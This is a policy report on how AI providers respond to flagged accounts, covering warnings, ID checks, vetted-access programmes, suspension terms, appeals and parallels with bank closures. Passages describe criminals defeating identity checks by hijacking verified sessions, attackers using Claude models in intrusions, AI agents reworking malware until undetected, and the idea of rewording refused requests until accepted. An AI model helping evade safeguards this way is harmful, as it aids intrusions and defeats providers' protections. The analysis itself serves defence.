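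OpenAI has changed how its coding tool, Codex, responds to flagged requests during the year. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog article from April, OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, and showed the user a notice. Repeated flags could divert everything the account sent. OpenAI's help page for the later GPT-5.6 models describes a gentler response, in which an extra check slows the reply and the user may be offered a retry on a weaker model called Luna. OpenAI says that Codex won't silently switch models through this control and that a notice doesn't mean the user broke a rule. However, a run of risky-looking requests can still bring extra checks on everything the account sends to the stronger models, including work unrelated to security or biology.

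A wrongly flagged customer is far better off with a slower or weaker model than with none, but limiting a real attacker in this way probably won't stop them. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic described in September, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were enough to break into an airline and a French retail chain. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger models, Fable and Mythos, but these have stricter safeguards, so attackers may still have wanted to use them.

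### Warnings and identity checks

A warning with a deadline suits people who can fix the problem themselves, such as an app maker with one bad user or a subscriber who unknowingly broke a rule. Warnings are much weaker if the provider keeps answering suspicious requests until the deadline, because an abuser can use that time to finish. OpenAI reduces this risk in its checks on biology requests by returning errors during the week's notice.

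Identity checks can prove that a real person holds an account, which helps people whom a provider has mistaken for bots or for duplicates of a banned user. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks businesses for a registration number as well. It allows several attempts because blurry photos and expired documents often cause failures. It does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable ID.

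Criminals have found ways around identity checks. Anthropic describes one group that used bots to pass identity verification on other companies' services and stored the approved accounts for later. The group also sent victims to copies of verification sites that relayed everything to the real sites. When a victim completed the genuine check, the group took over the verified session. A passed check is therefore evidence that somebody with an ID was present once, but it is weak evidence of who controls the account now and no evidence of whether a real, named customer is misusing the service.

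Identity checks may still slow abusers who need many accounts. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that OpenAI would let one ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. A reseller who lost a verified organisation would have to use another person's documents or wait up to 90 days.

### Vetted access for security researchers

Security researchers can be mistaken for attackers because the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, published in February 2026, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or an attacker planning to exploit one. Providers therefore offer to vet users in advance and refuse fewer requests from those they approve.

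A flag on a vetted account is also weaker evidence of abuse. If only 0.1% of vetted accounts were abusive, a flag from the same detector would give a *p* of 16% instead of 66%. A provider that treats flags on vetted accounts like flags on other accounts ignores what it learned from the vetting.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue level for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and a Red level for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or those it has permission to test. Individuals can currently apply for Blue but not Red. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give testers the advanced cyber abilities of its Astra model first and then extend access through Blue. Blue users now get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has Red, and fewer refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, require Red. Even an independent researcher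 whom OpenAI has thoroughly checked therefore faces the standard safeguards on all of these models.

Anthropic's programme has three levels, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Level | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

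Vetted accounts are valuable to thieves, so both companies attach security conditions. Daybreak users must have a hardware security key, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026). Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days and bars them from using long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. The seven-day rule is one of the more useful in either programme, because it would have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates from using one stolen key for about three weeks.

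Criminals have also tried to get into restricted programmes. Anthropic says one Russian-speaking group made more than a dozen different attempts to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

Vetting can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later, and suggests that approval favours people with published work and a recognisable employer. That would leave out many beginners and hobbyists, and a project such as taking apart your own television doesn't fit neatly into either company's list of approved uses.

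Other people can't get in because of how they buy access. In *Cyber blocks*, a user of the coding tool Cursor said Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, but they could find no way to do so. A Cursor employee replied that enterprise customers would come first. Anthropic now has a procedure for such platforms, but users still need an enrolment link from the platform. Biologists face a similar problem at OpenAI, which considers only researchers at approved organisations. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist with an individual subscription complained that they were limited in half their work and couldn't apply.

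The worst failure is when the people who most need vetting can't get it. Vaughan's August article collects complaints from Codex users that ordinary words such as "token" or "sync" triggered warnings, that the warnings continued in unrelated sessions, and that flagged accounts sometimes couldn't complete the verification meant to fix the problem. A provider could avoid the last problem by keeping the verification page open to every flagged account.

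### Google Cloud's "targeted response"

In August 2026 Google Cloud described how it combines several of these measures. According to Mitchell, Google slows traffic connected with suspected AI misuse or cryptocurrency mining while letting the customer's legitimate traffic continue. For complicated AI systems, its abuse and support teams work together to isolate the suspicious calls. It can also restrict a compromised user's login to stop an attacker moving to other accounts. It suspends a project only as a last resort, when there is serious risk to its platform or the customer's finances, and the customer can appeal.

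This is close to what the formula recommends, but it describes an approach and commits Google to very little. In its suspension guidelines, Google Cloud tells project owners that they must fix a violation "immediately" and that it may suspend the project if they don't. It doesn't promise to slow traffic first or to allow a minimum time for repairs. Its strongest assurance about interruptions to customers' work is "We strive to ensure that our interventions don't impact your critical work."

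The exception for protecting the customer's finances is also broad. A thief with a stolen Gemini key can run up thousands of dollars in charges overnight, so most serious cases of LLMjacking would qualify for suspension as a last resort. Suspending the project may help an owner who is asleep during the theft, but blocking the key would usually save the same money.

Google has responded to an embarrassing suspension before. In 2018, eWeek reported, it apologised to the wind-turbine monitoring company within days of the company's public complaint. On 18 July, Google Cloud published *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). The Railway suspension happened three months before the August description, so it can't show whether Google has changed its practice since.

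Google's description leaves out one narrower measure, which is to let suspended customers keep the access they need to secure a compromised project. Google Cloud tells customers to clean up the project and then appeal, but a suspension can prevent them from cleaning it up. The operators who posted *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources* in April were ready to replace every credential but couldn't get in to do it. The customer in *GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* was locked out of the key management pages and had waited more than a week for an answer to their appeal.

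In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, another customer proposed temporary, restricted administrator access for repairs. Google could stop all the project's services but let the owner read the logs and delete keys. A thief with the owner's login would want the same access, so Google would need to recheck the owner's identity first and should probably block the creation of new credentials in this mode.

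### Attacks that finish within hours

Gradual measures, such as a seven-day warning, are too slow for attacks that take only hours. Anthropic found that the attackers in one ShinyHunters break-in stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first getting in. In another, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

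Warnings also alert attackers, who can hurry, erase their traces or move to another stolen key. Partial measures may even help them improve. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Similar software could reword refused requests until they were accepted. A full suspension gives an attacker much less to learn from.

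These are strong reasons not to rely on warnings when a break-in may be under way, but they are weaker reasons against a narrow measure that takes effect at once, such as blocking a key. Blocking a key need not take longer than suspending an account if the provider fixes delays like the one Aikido found. The attacker will notice either action, but the provider doesn't have to explain how it detected them. If the provider was wrong, it can unblock the key while the customer's other software keeps running. Lifting a broad suspension doesn't always undo the damage. For Railway's customers, a suspension of about 20 minutes led to an eight-hour outage.

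A narrow block is not enough against a thief with administrator rights, who can create keys as fast as the provider blocks them. If blocking one key stops only 10% of the break-in instead of 90%, the threshold for a full suspension falls from 51% back to about 10%. A provider can also reasonably close accounts at once if nothing depends on them, such as a batch that a reseller opened last week with one payment card.

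Often the provider won't know which situation it is in until it tries the narrow measure. If it blocks a key and the same traffic reappears on a new one minutes later, the sender can create keys, which makes a full suspension easier to justify. But an innocent customer whose own software set off the alarm would probably also make a new key and carry on, so the provider should ask the owner what happened before treating the new key as proof of abuse.

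## Notice, reasons and appeal

Asking the owner what happened is one part of what lawyers call due process, the steps that make a decision against someone fair. For a suspended account, due process has six parts: notice of the suspension, a reason stating what the provider believes the customer did, a chance for the customer to answer, review of that answer by someone with no stake in the original decision, a decision soon enough to matter, and a remedy for the harm if the provider was wrong.

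If a provider leaves out notice, reasons or appeal, the other two can become useless. Sungat, in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, says that OpenAI did not name a specific violation at any stage. An innocent customer who is not given a reason can only guess at the accusation and deny it. A guilty customer will do the same, so a reviewer learns little from either denial.

A provider can also formally offer notice, reasons and an appeal but deliver little in practice. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) describes how Twitter locked his account in 2021, seconds after he tweeted that he looked forward to oil executives facing capital punishment. Twitter named the rule, which he found clear and well explained. But the appeal form seemed to allow no more characters than a tweet, and the rejection, which arrived three days later, was an unfilled template. He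 tried another form, heard nothing for three weeks and gave up. Grimm had arguably broken the rule, but the appeal process would have worked no better for an innocent user.

### How much process a suspension needs

The due process clauses of the US Constitution bind the federal and state governments, not private companies. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a free speech case, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that YouTube's large public role subjected it to the constitutional limits on government. A suspended customer's rights therefore come from the contract and from statutes.

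Courts have nevertheless spent decades working out how much process different decisions deserve, and their method is useful for private ones too. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing medical reports, without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the existing procedure gets the decision wrong, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
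3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence which he could answer in writing, and that he could have a full hearing later and receive back payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on and the decisions often depended on whether officials believed them.

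A provider may be able to decide some suspensions from its own records, but for others it has to ask the customer. If it suspects resale because 40 accounts share a payment card, the records may be enough. If it suspects an attack because someone is taking apart a television's software, the records can't show whose television it is.

Suppose that 10% of suspensions are wrong and that a prompt human review would catch 60% of the mistakes. If a wrongful suspension would cost a hobbyist $200, reviewing a hobbyist's case would prevent an average loss of $12. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $15, so reviewing every such case is not quite worth it. If a wrongful suspension would cost a company with a live product $50,000, a review would prevent an average loss of $3,000, and even four hours of work would cost only $240.

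Reviewing the hobbyist's suspension is easier to justify if the provider reviews only the suspensions that people appeal. If 30% of those are wrong, a review prevents an average loss of $36, more than twice its cost. The hobbyist should get some safeguards regardless because they cost so little. For example, once a provider has recorded which rule it applied and roughly when the conduct took place, it can include both in the suspension email at almost no cost, although providers worry that detailed reasons help abusers.

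Some hobbyists stand to lose more than $200. A Google customer whose suspension takes away their email may also lose access to their bank and job applications, which would bring the first factor much closer to the company's.

The three factors support review after suspension less strongly than Eldridge's defeat might suggest. He could wait because he would get his money back if he won. A company that wins its appeal after a week gets its account back, but not the clients who left or the wages it paid to idle staff, and the provider will normally have excluded liability for both. A provider that is less willing to make good such losses ought to check more carefully before it suspends an account.

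### What individual customers can expect

Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals appeal but promise them little else. OpenAI's terms had no appeal mechanism until November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023). The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

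| | Anthropic | OpenAI outside Europe | OpenAI in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it may act against a suspected breach | If it believes the customer broke the terms | If it determines that the customer did | If it determines so "reasonably and objectively" |
| Warning before a ban | None promised, except for inactive accounts | None promised, except for inactive accounts | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions |
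| Appeal | Form, after logging in | Through support | Through support |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | None |
| Refund after a ban | None for a violation, otherwise the unused part | Only where the law requires one | No specific rule for bans |
| If the appeal fails | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration or a small claims court | The customer's local courts |

The terms in the European column are the most generous because consumer law there limits what a company can put in its terms. A judge can test a company's decision against the words "reasonably and objectively", whereas under Anthropic's wording a customer would have to argue about what the company believed. OpenAI also promises Europeans "reasonable skill and care". It gives them advance notice so they can export their data, except where it thinks continued access would cause damage, as it usually will with an account it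 has flagged as dangerous.

Anthropic gives no refund when it ends a subscription because of a violation. If it ends one for any other reason, it refunds the unused part to customers who subscribed on its website. A customer who subscribed there and was banned by mistake committed no violation, so on a plain reading they are owed a refund. They would probably have to win their appeal to get it, and by then they might prefer reinstatement to a refund.

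Few people will take these disputes any further. Outside Europe, OpenAI requires up to 60 days of informal negotiation before arbitration, although customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Under the standard terms, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI.

Anthropic appears to give banned users better access to their data than OpenAI does. According to Anthropic, people banned from its Free, Pro and Max plans can still log in and export their data without asking anyone, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This matters because lost work may be unrecoverable even if the ban is reversed. OpenAI lets individual subscribers export their data from ChatGPT's settings, but only while they are logged in, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200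 Pro subscribers* (2026). It is unclear whether people locked out of their accounts can use the company's privacy portal instead.

Appeal forms suit some innocent customers better than others. On its help page, OpenAI asks for user and organisation ID numbers, any relevant context, the dates of a suspected compromise, details of unrecognised charges and the steps taken to fix the problem. A customer whose account was hijacked can provide these details, but one whom OpenAI has mistaken for an attacker has no compromise or fix to report, and can offer only ID numbers and "relevant context" about an accusation that OpenAI may not have explained.

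### What business customers can expect

Businesses get more protection when a provider ends their contract than when it suspends them. Under a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic must describe a serious breach to the customer and allow 30 days to fix it before ending the contract. But ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* quotes another clause from the same terms, as they stood in May 2026, that lets Anthropic suspend all or part of the service if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking its rules. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

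A suspension with no end date can do the same damage as a termination. If Anthropic chooses to terminate a company's contract for a breach, the company is entitled to keep using Claude for 30 days while it repairs the breach. A company suspended for 30 days loses the service for that whole period. Anthropic softened this in an earlier version of its terms, *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), by promising reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause was fixed, but it set no time limit there either.

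OpenAI used to promise businesses a little more. Its *Business Terms* committed it to make reasonable efforts to notify customers and let them try to resolve the problem before a suspension. OpenAI replaced those terms with a new Services Agreement on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so customers can't rely on the old wording. They may also lose money, because OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow it to suspend or cancel a prepaid balance along with the account.

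The large cloud companies, which are used to hosting other businesses, have traditionally been more specific. Google Cloud's platform terms have given customers 24 hours after a request to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy, which is more definite than the "immediately" in its suspension guidelines. But the terms also let Google suspend a customer at once if it suspects unauthorized access. That exception covers most customers whose accounts are hijacked, so these innocent customers may get less warning than customers who broke a rule. Microsoft's online subscription agreement has long limited a suspension to the smallest necessary part of the service and required advance notice unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately. Neither company promises to decide an appeal by a fixed time.

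For personal Google accounts, the limit on the number of appeals may matter more than how long they take. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, from a group campaigning against account lockouts, notes that Google allows at most two appeals in some situations. A customer who uses the first to guess at what Google suspects has only one left by the time they learn the reason.

Suspending a whole organisation raises the question of who may appeal. Anthropic now offers a "Request a review" button to every member in good standing of an organisation on hold. This would have spared alpinisme's colleagues the confusion of filing personal appeals when the ban was on their employer.

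Members can use the button to ask for a review, but they can't explain the unusual activity if they don't know what it was. Administrators might be able to find out, but they need to know which account or key caused the alarm and when. Anthropic also gives no deadline for the review. The suspended company's customers have no button, although they may be losing as much as its staff.

### Rights under European law

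Among statutes, the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving customers due process. The duties it imposes depend on what a service does with material its users supply. A hosting service stores the material, and an online platform also makes it available to the public.

- Under Article 17, a hosting service that closes an account because the user's material is illegal or breaks its terms must explain why. It has to give the facts it relied on, the rule, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision.
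- Under Article 20, a platform must accept free complaints for at least six months after the decision and deal with them diligently. Qualified staff have to supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.
- Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

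A chatbot does not fit these categories well. Most of a conversation is text that the provider's model writes for one person, so it is neither the user's material nor public. In its EU report, Anthropic accepts only that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act. Web search is apparently one of them, since the report describes how Anthropic and its search supplier block illegal web addresses. Publishing something made with Claude, or sharing a conversation by public link, looks like another, because Anthropic then stores a user's material and shows it to anyone who visits.

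Somebody banned over a private conversation has a harder argument. They could say that Anthropic is a hosting service because it stores their prompts and files at their request. If so, Article 17 would apply, but Articles 20 and 21 would not, because they cover only platforms. Small platforms are mostly exempt from those two articles.

The protection also depends on the reason for the ban. All three articles concern decisions about a user's material, so they fit a ban for writing malware much better than one for sharing a payment card with a banned account, living in an unsupported country or looking like a bot. They might have given little help to Noah, whom Google suspected of being a bot. The act may therefore give the least protection to the misidentified customers who receive the least explanation.

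The Commission's decision to put ChatGPT in the act's strictest tier doesn't automatically fill these gaps. That tier covers very large platforms and very large search engines, but only platform users have the right to an internal complaint. The provider of a chatbot regulated for its search feature would have to assess risks and undergo audits, but might not have to give a banned user a human decision on their appeal.

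The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that use online platforms does not protect most business customers of AI providers, because it covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. It requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends a business, to give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether and, unless the platform is small, to have an internal complaints process. A shop that sells through a chatbot's own marketplace could claim these protections, but a shop that pays for an API key to run a chatbot on its own website could not, because the provider is selling it software, not introducing it to buyers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws had overtaken much of it, but repeal would change little for most AI customers.

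The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers individuals another route. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, because it thought the human involvement was little more than symbolic. An AI user would also have to show that losing the account had a significant enough effect. A freelancer who earns a living with a coding tool has a fair chance of showing this, but a hobbyist probably doesn't.

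### How appeals go in practice

The most detailed recent complaints come from OpenAI's account closures over a weekend in November 2026. VPNLab.io collects several of them. One Pro subscriber, who said OpenAI had closed their account over a supposed link to a banned one, lost an appeal after about an hour. Another person, who said they had paid for about four years, lost a first appeal within minutes. OpenAI rejected their second, fuller appeal about a minute after they sent it, which they thought was too fast for a person to have read it. Support then answered every message by referring them back to the closed appeal.

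Some suspended users never find out how to start an appeal. OpenAI tells users to appeal through the link in the email announcing the deactivation. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user whose work had stopped said the email contained no link, only an instruction to contact the help centre. In *Request for Human Review*, chenning_zhu asked on the developer forum instead, and the replies pointed back to the link or the general appeal form. Belo's only way to appeal to Anthropic was reportedly a Google Form. Anthropic's *Account Ban Appeal*, an earlier version of the form, warned that replies would be slow because of recent launches, and the current appeals page carries much the same warning.

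A human may have considered the case even though the rejection came within a minute. OpenAI might have finished its investigation before the ban and closed the second appeal automatically as a duplicate. But in that case nobody considered what the customer wrote in the second appeal, and a chance to respond is of little use once the decision is final.

rvarella's exchange in *Account Deactivated* is more troubling because it doesn't depend only on a banned user's word. rvarella asked why OpenAI was denying appeals after a bug had deactivated accounts. The reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, confirmed that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. If any of those people had already appealed and lost, a reviewer had upheld a ban that nobody had decided to impose, and should have found no reason for it if they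 looked.

A successful appeal doesn't always restore what the customer had. VPNLab.io mentions a subscriber whose account OpenAI returned with an apology about a week after complaints in June, but on the free plan. A full remedy would restore the subscription and any prepaid balance as well as the login. In *My account has been deactivated*, a customer reported losing access to about $400 of prepaid credit along with the account.

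Public attention seems to help customers regain their accounts. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports that Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, regained his Claude account within hours, after his suspension drew notice online. Noah was back within a day of his post going viral. But log4j waited 11 days, even though a well-known OpenAI researcher had discussed the problem in public.

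This pattern may have innocent explanations. Well-known people may be easier to identify, and a provider may reverse many bans within hours for customers who never post about it. Still, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) also found that public visibility and alliances were among the factors that shaped the outcome in 43 cases where people had challenged an AI system or the institution using it. Wins were often partial or reversible. The cases were mostly prominent ones chosen for good documentation, and concerned matters such as grading and policing, so the study supports the general pattern but gives no rate for account bans.

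Reports like these can show that a failure happens, especially when several strangers describe the same problem or the company confirms part of the story. Like the posts about the November closures, they can't show how often it happens. The complaints are most useful for deciding what to measure. A provider could publish the median time to a decision, the share of appeals that a person read, and the success rate of cases that reached staff through social media compared with the rest. If the social media cases succeeded much more often even after allowing for the type of customer, the ordinary appeals process would be leaving people suspended whom a reviewer would clear.

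### Meta's automated appeals

Meta's experience in 2026 shows how an appeal can go wrong when software both flags accounts and reviews appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. In March, Meta said it would rely more on AI both to judge which accounts broke its rules and to handle appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did that work. Also in March, it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. She appealed and lost a week later, and Meta told her she could not request another review.

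Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta for explanations and human review.

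Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times raised. This defence is reasonable, and the new software may well be better on average. But if the rate of mistakes fell by 13% while the number of enforcement actions rose by 10%, total mistakes would fall by only about 4%. At Meta's scale, that would still leave many people who need a hearing. Grimm calculates from the EU's database of moderation decisions that platforms closed more than 10 million accounts a month in the second half of 2025, with Meta responsible for the vast majority. If 1% of 10 million closures were wrong, that would be 100,000 a month.

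The accuracy of the first decision also does not measure the quality of the appeal. Suppose a system wrongly bans 1,000 people. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 200 of them locked out. A second program trained on the same examples and shown the same evidence might repeat most of the mistakes and leave 900 locked out. It could be very accurate on average and still be nearly useless to this group, for the same reason that repeated flags on a reverse engineer's requests add little evidence.

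A reviewer needs to be independent and have new information, and a human reviewer can lack both. The person who reportedly confirmed the false alarm at Belo may have seen only the flagged messages. A well-designed program could at least check whether the account had a new login from abroad just before the offence, which would have been useful in Rodney's case.

Easy automated restoration is also risky. In May, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Any process for returning accounts to their owners will sometimes give one to a convincing thief, so a provider that speeds up its appeals also has to strengthen its identity checks.

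### Whether providers can afford it

Providers can correctly object that they ban millions of throwaway accounts and can't hold an inquiry into each. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in early 2026. If each ban took 45 minutes to review and each reviewer worked 900 hours in six months, Anthropic would need 9,500 reviewers. They would spend most of their time on accounts that scripts had opened and that nobody missed after the ban.

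But few of those bans lead to an appeal, and some appeals need more attention than others. The next table divides the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in that period into three groups by payment history and dependence. The total is real, but the division and the times are invented.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Staff time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts with no payment history | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 25,000 |
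| Established individuals | 90,000 | 45 minutes | 67,500 |
| Organisations and owners of live products | 8,000 | 4 hours | 32,000 |
| Total | 398,000 | | 124,500 |

This would take about 140 reviewers and cost about $7.5 million over six months at $60 an hour. Giving every appeal four hours would take almost 1,800 reviewers and cost about $95 million. If Anthropic also spent four hours checking each of 10,000 organisations before suspending them, it would need about 45 more people, which a large provider could afford.

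A better process would attract more appeals, including from abusers who now think appealing is pointless. If appeals from new accounts tripled, spending five minutes on each extra appeal would take about 55 more reviewers. Providers also have some defence against deliberate flooding. OpenAI forbids European users from misusing the appeals process with "manifestly unfounded submissions". European lawmakers drew a similar distinction in Article 17, which does not require providers to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial material posted in high volume.

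*No AI Lockout* cites Google's announcement in November 2025 that it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80% and was resolving 99% of their appeals within 24 hours. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show whether the appeals were decided correctly, since an automated system could reject every appeal within that time. They do suggest that a large company can answer appeals from paying customers within a day.

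The weak point of a tiered scheme is deciding who belongs in each tier. Payment history alone is a poor guide because resellers pay too, sometimes with stolen cards and sometimes in large amounts. It would also put a student with two years of coursework on the free plan in the same tier as an account that a script opened last night. Account age and varied, ordinary use would help separate these accounts, although a patient fraudster can fake both signals. A thief who hijacks a good customer's account inherits its high standing, but the provider can still block the key at once, and the better treatment consists mainly of contacting the real owner quickly.

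It is harder for a provider to see how much a customer depends on its account. An API key may run an experiment or a clinic's appointment system, and the traffic can look the same. A provider could let customers register a live product in advance, verify their identity and name two emergency contacts. This would take an honest company about an hour. A fraudster could register too, but would have to attach a verified identity to the account, and a false registration would be evidence of abuse.

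Each group also needs an appeal deadline that matches what its members stand to lose, perhaps a few hours for a registered product and a week for a subscriber. There should be a consequence if the provider misses the deadline. For example, the suspension could ease automatically, giving a registered company a limited quota or a weaker model until somebody decides its case. Accounts opened in bulk should not get this partial access, because abusers would file thousands of appeals to make the provider miss its deadlines. Neither should a customer whom the provider has good reason to think is carrying out a break-in, though the provider should be able to find a reviewer for such a case before the deadline.

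## Account closures by banks and payment platforms, and the case for secrecy

AI providers worry that abusers will learn from detailed explanations of suspensions. Banks have the same worry, and the law forbids them to disclose some information. Regulators and courts have argued for decades over what banks may keep from their customers, so banking is a useful case for judging how much secrecy is needed for enforcement.

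### From an alert to a closed account

A closure often begins with an alert. Software compares a customer's transactions with fixed rules, with the customer's own history or with similar customers, and staff add cases they notice themselves. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives sample filters, including one that flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another that flags repeated sums of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 in 15 days.

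Staff then investigate and decide whether to send the government a suspicious activity report. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. A transaction that is unusual for the customer also counts if the bank looks into it and finds no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first, and must telephone the authorities at once about a crime in progress.

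After filing a report, the bank decides separately whether to close the account, and it may keep the customer. FFIEC tells examiners to check that banks have procedures for considering closure when suspicious activity continues. A customer could therefore be the subject of several reports without noticing anything, then find the account closed.

Banks have good reason to report suspicious activity when in doubt. Federal law protects them from lawsuits over their reports, and breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, can lead to large penalties. *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, lists more than $1.3 billion in such penalties that year. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

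The FBI arrested 5,957 people that year whom it could link to suspicious activity reports or to routine reports of large cash payments. That is about one arrest for every 800 suspicious activity reports. The other 799 did not necessarily concern innocent people, because other agencies also make arrests and several reports may concern one suspect. In its programme on complex financial crime, the FBI matched 5,257 people to 14,167 reports. Still, a report is a lead for investigators, so a bank that closes an account on the same evidence does so without a finding of guilt.

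### What a bank may not say

US banks may not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal its existence. A bank that is subpoenaed for a report must notify FinCEN and refuse to produce it. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies in September, gives three reasons for this secrecy, none of which is about protecting the software that raised the alert. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

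The ban also doesn't cover the facts behind the report. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious payment with the customer. It may also say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, even if a shrewd customer could guess that a report exists. *Talk to Your Customers* (Subject to Inquiry, 2026), a law firm's blog post, concludes that this is probably more than some institutions thought they could say. But FinCEN's statement doesn't require banks to explain anything, so a bank can still close an account with a form letter.

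The United Kingdom's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes "tipping off" a crime. People who work in banking and other regulated businesses may not reveal that somebody has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Court of Appeal considered the offence for the first time in 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026) describes how the Serious Fraud Office asked a solicitor, William Osmond, about a client's £4 million loan. Osmond phoned the client the next day and travelled to Malta, where the client lived, the following week. His lawyers argued that the wider investigation was already public knowledge, but the court held that telling someone about one strand of a known investigation can still be a tip-off. Osmond received a suspended nine-month sentence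 for this and for forging a back-dated letter of engagement that he gave the investigators.

Mishcon de Reya advises regulated businesses to assume that telling a client about any investigation carries a risk. The advice is sensible for the businesses but hard on innocent clients. A bank could often explain why it distrusts a payment without mentioning a report or an investigation. But its employees will probably not try, because they could go to prison for saying too much and face no comparable penalty for saying too little.

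### De-risking

Banks also close the accounts of customers they don't suspect of anything. In a practice called de-risking, they drop whole classes of customers because checking each one costs too much. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from a small remittance firm, which sends migrants' money to their families abroad, and that monitoring the firm properly costs $5,000. The bank loses $3,000 a year even if the firm is honest. An appeal would be useless, because proving the firm's innocence would not make it cheaper to monitor.

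In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the money transfer firms that responded, and 45% of their agents, said they could no longer get banking services. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money laundering risk, though some of those closures were presumably justified. The office also reviewed 18 American-funded aid projects in high-risk countries and found that the organisations running seven of them had had trouble with banks, such as delayed or refused transfers.

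Charities seem to face delayed transfers more often than account closures. The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, surveyed US nonprofits working abroad and reported in 2017 that about two thirds had banking problems. Over a third had experienced delayed transfers, and about 6% had lost an account. Surveys like these depend on what customers believe happened, and because banks often don't explain their decisions, some respondents may have blamed de-risking for a closure that had another cause.

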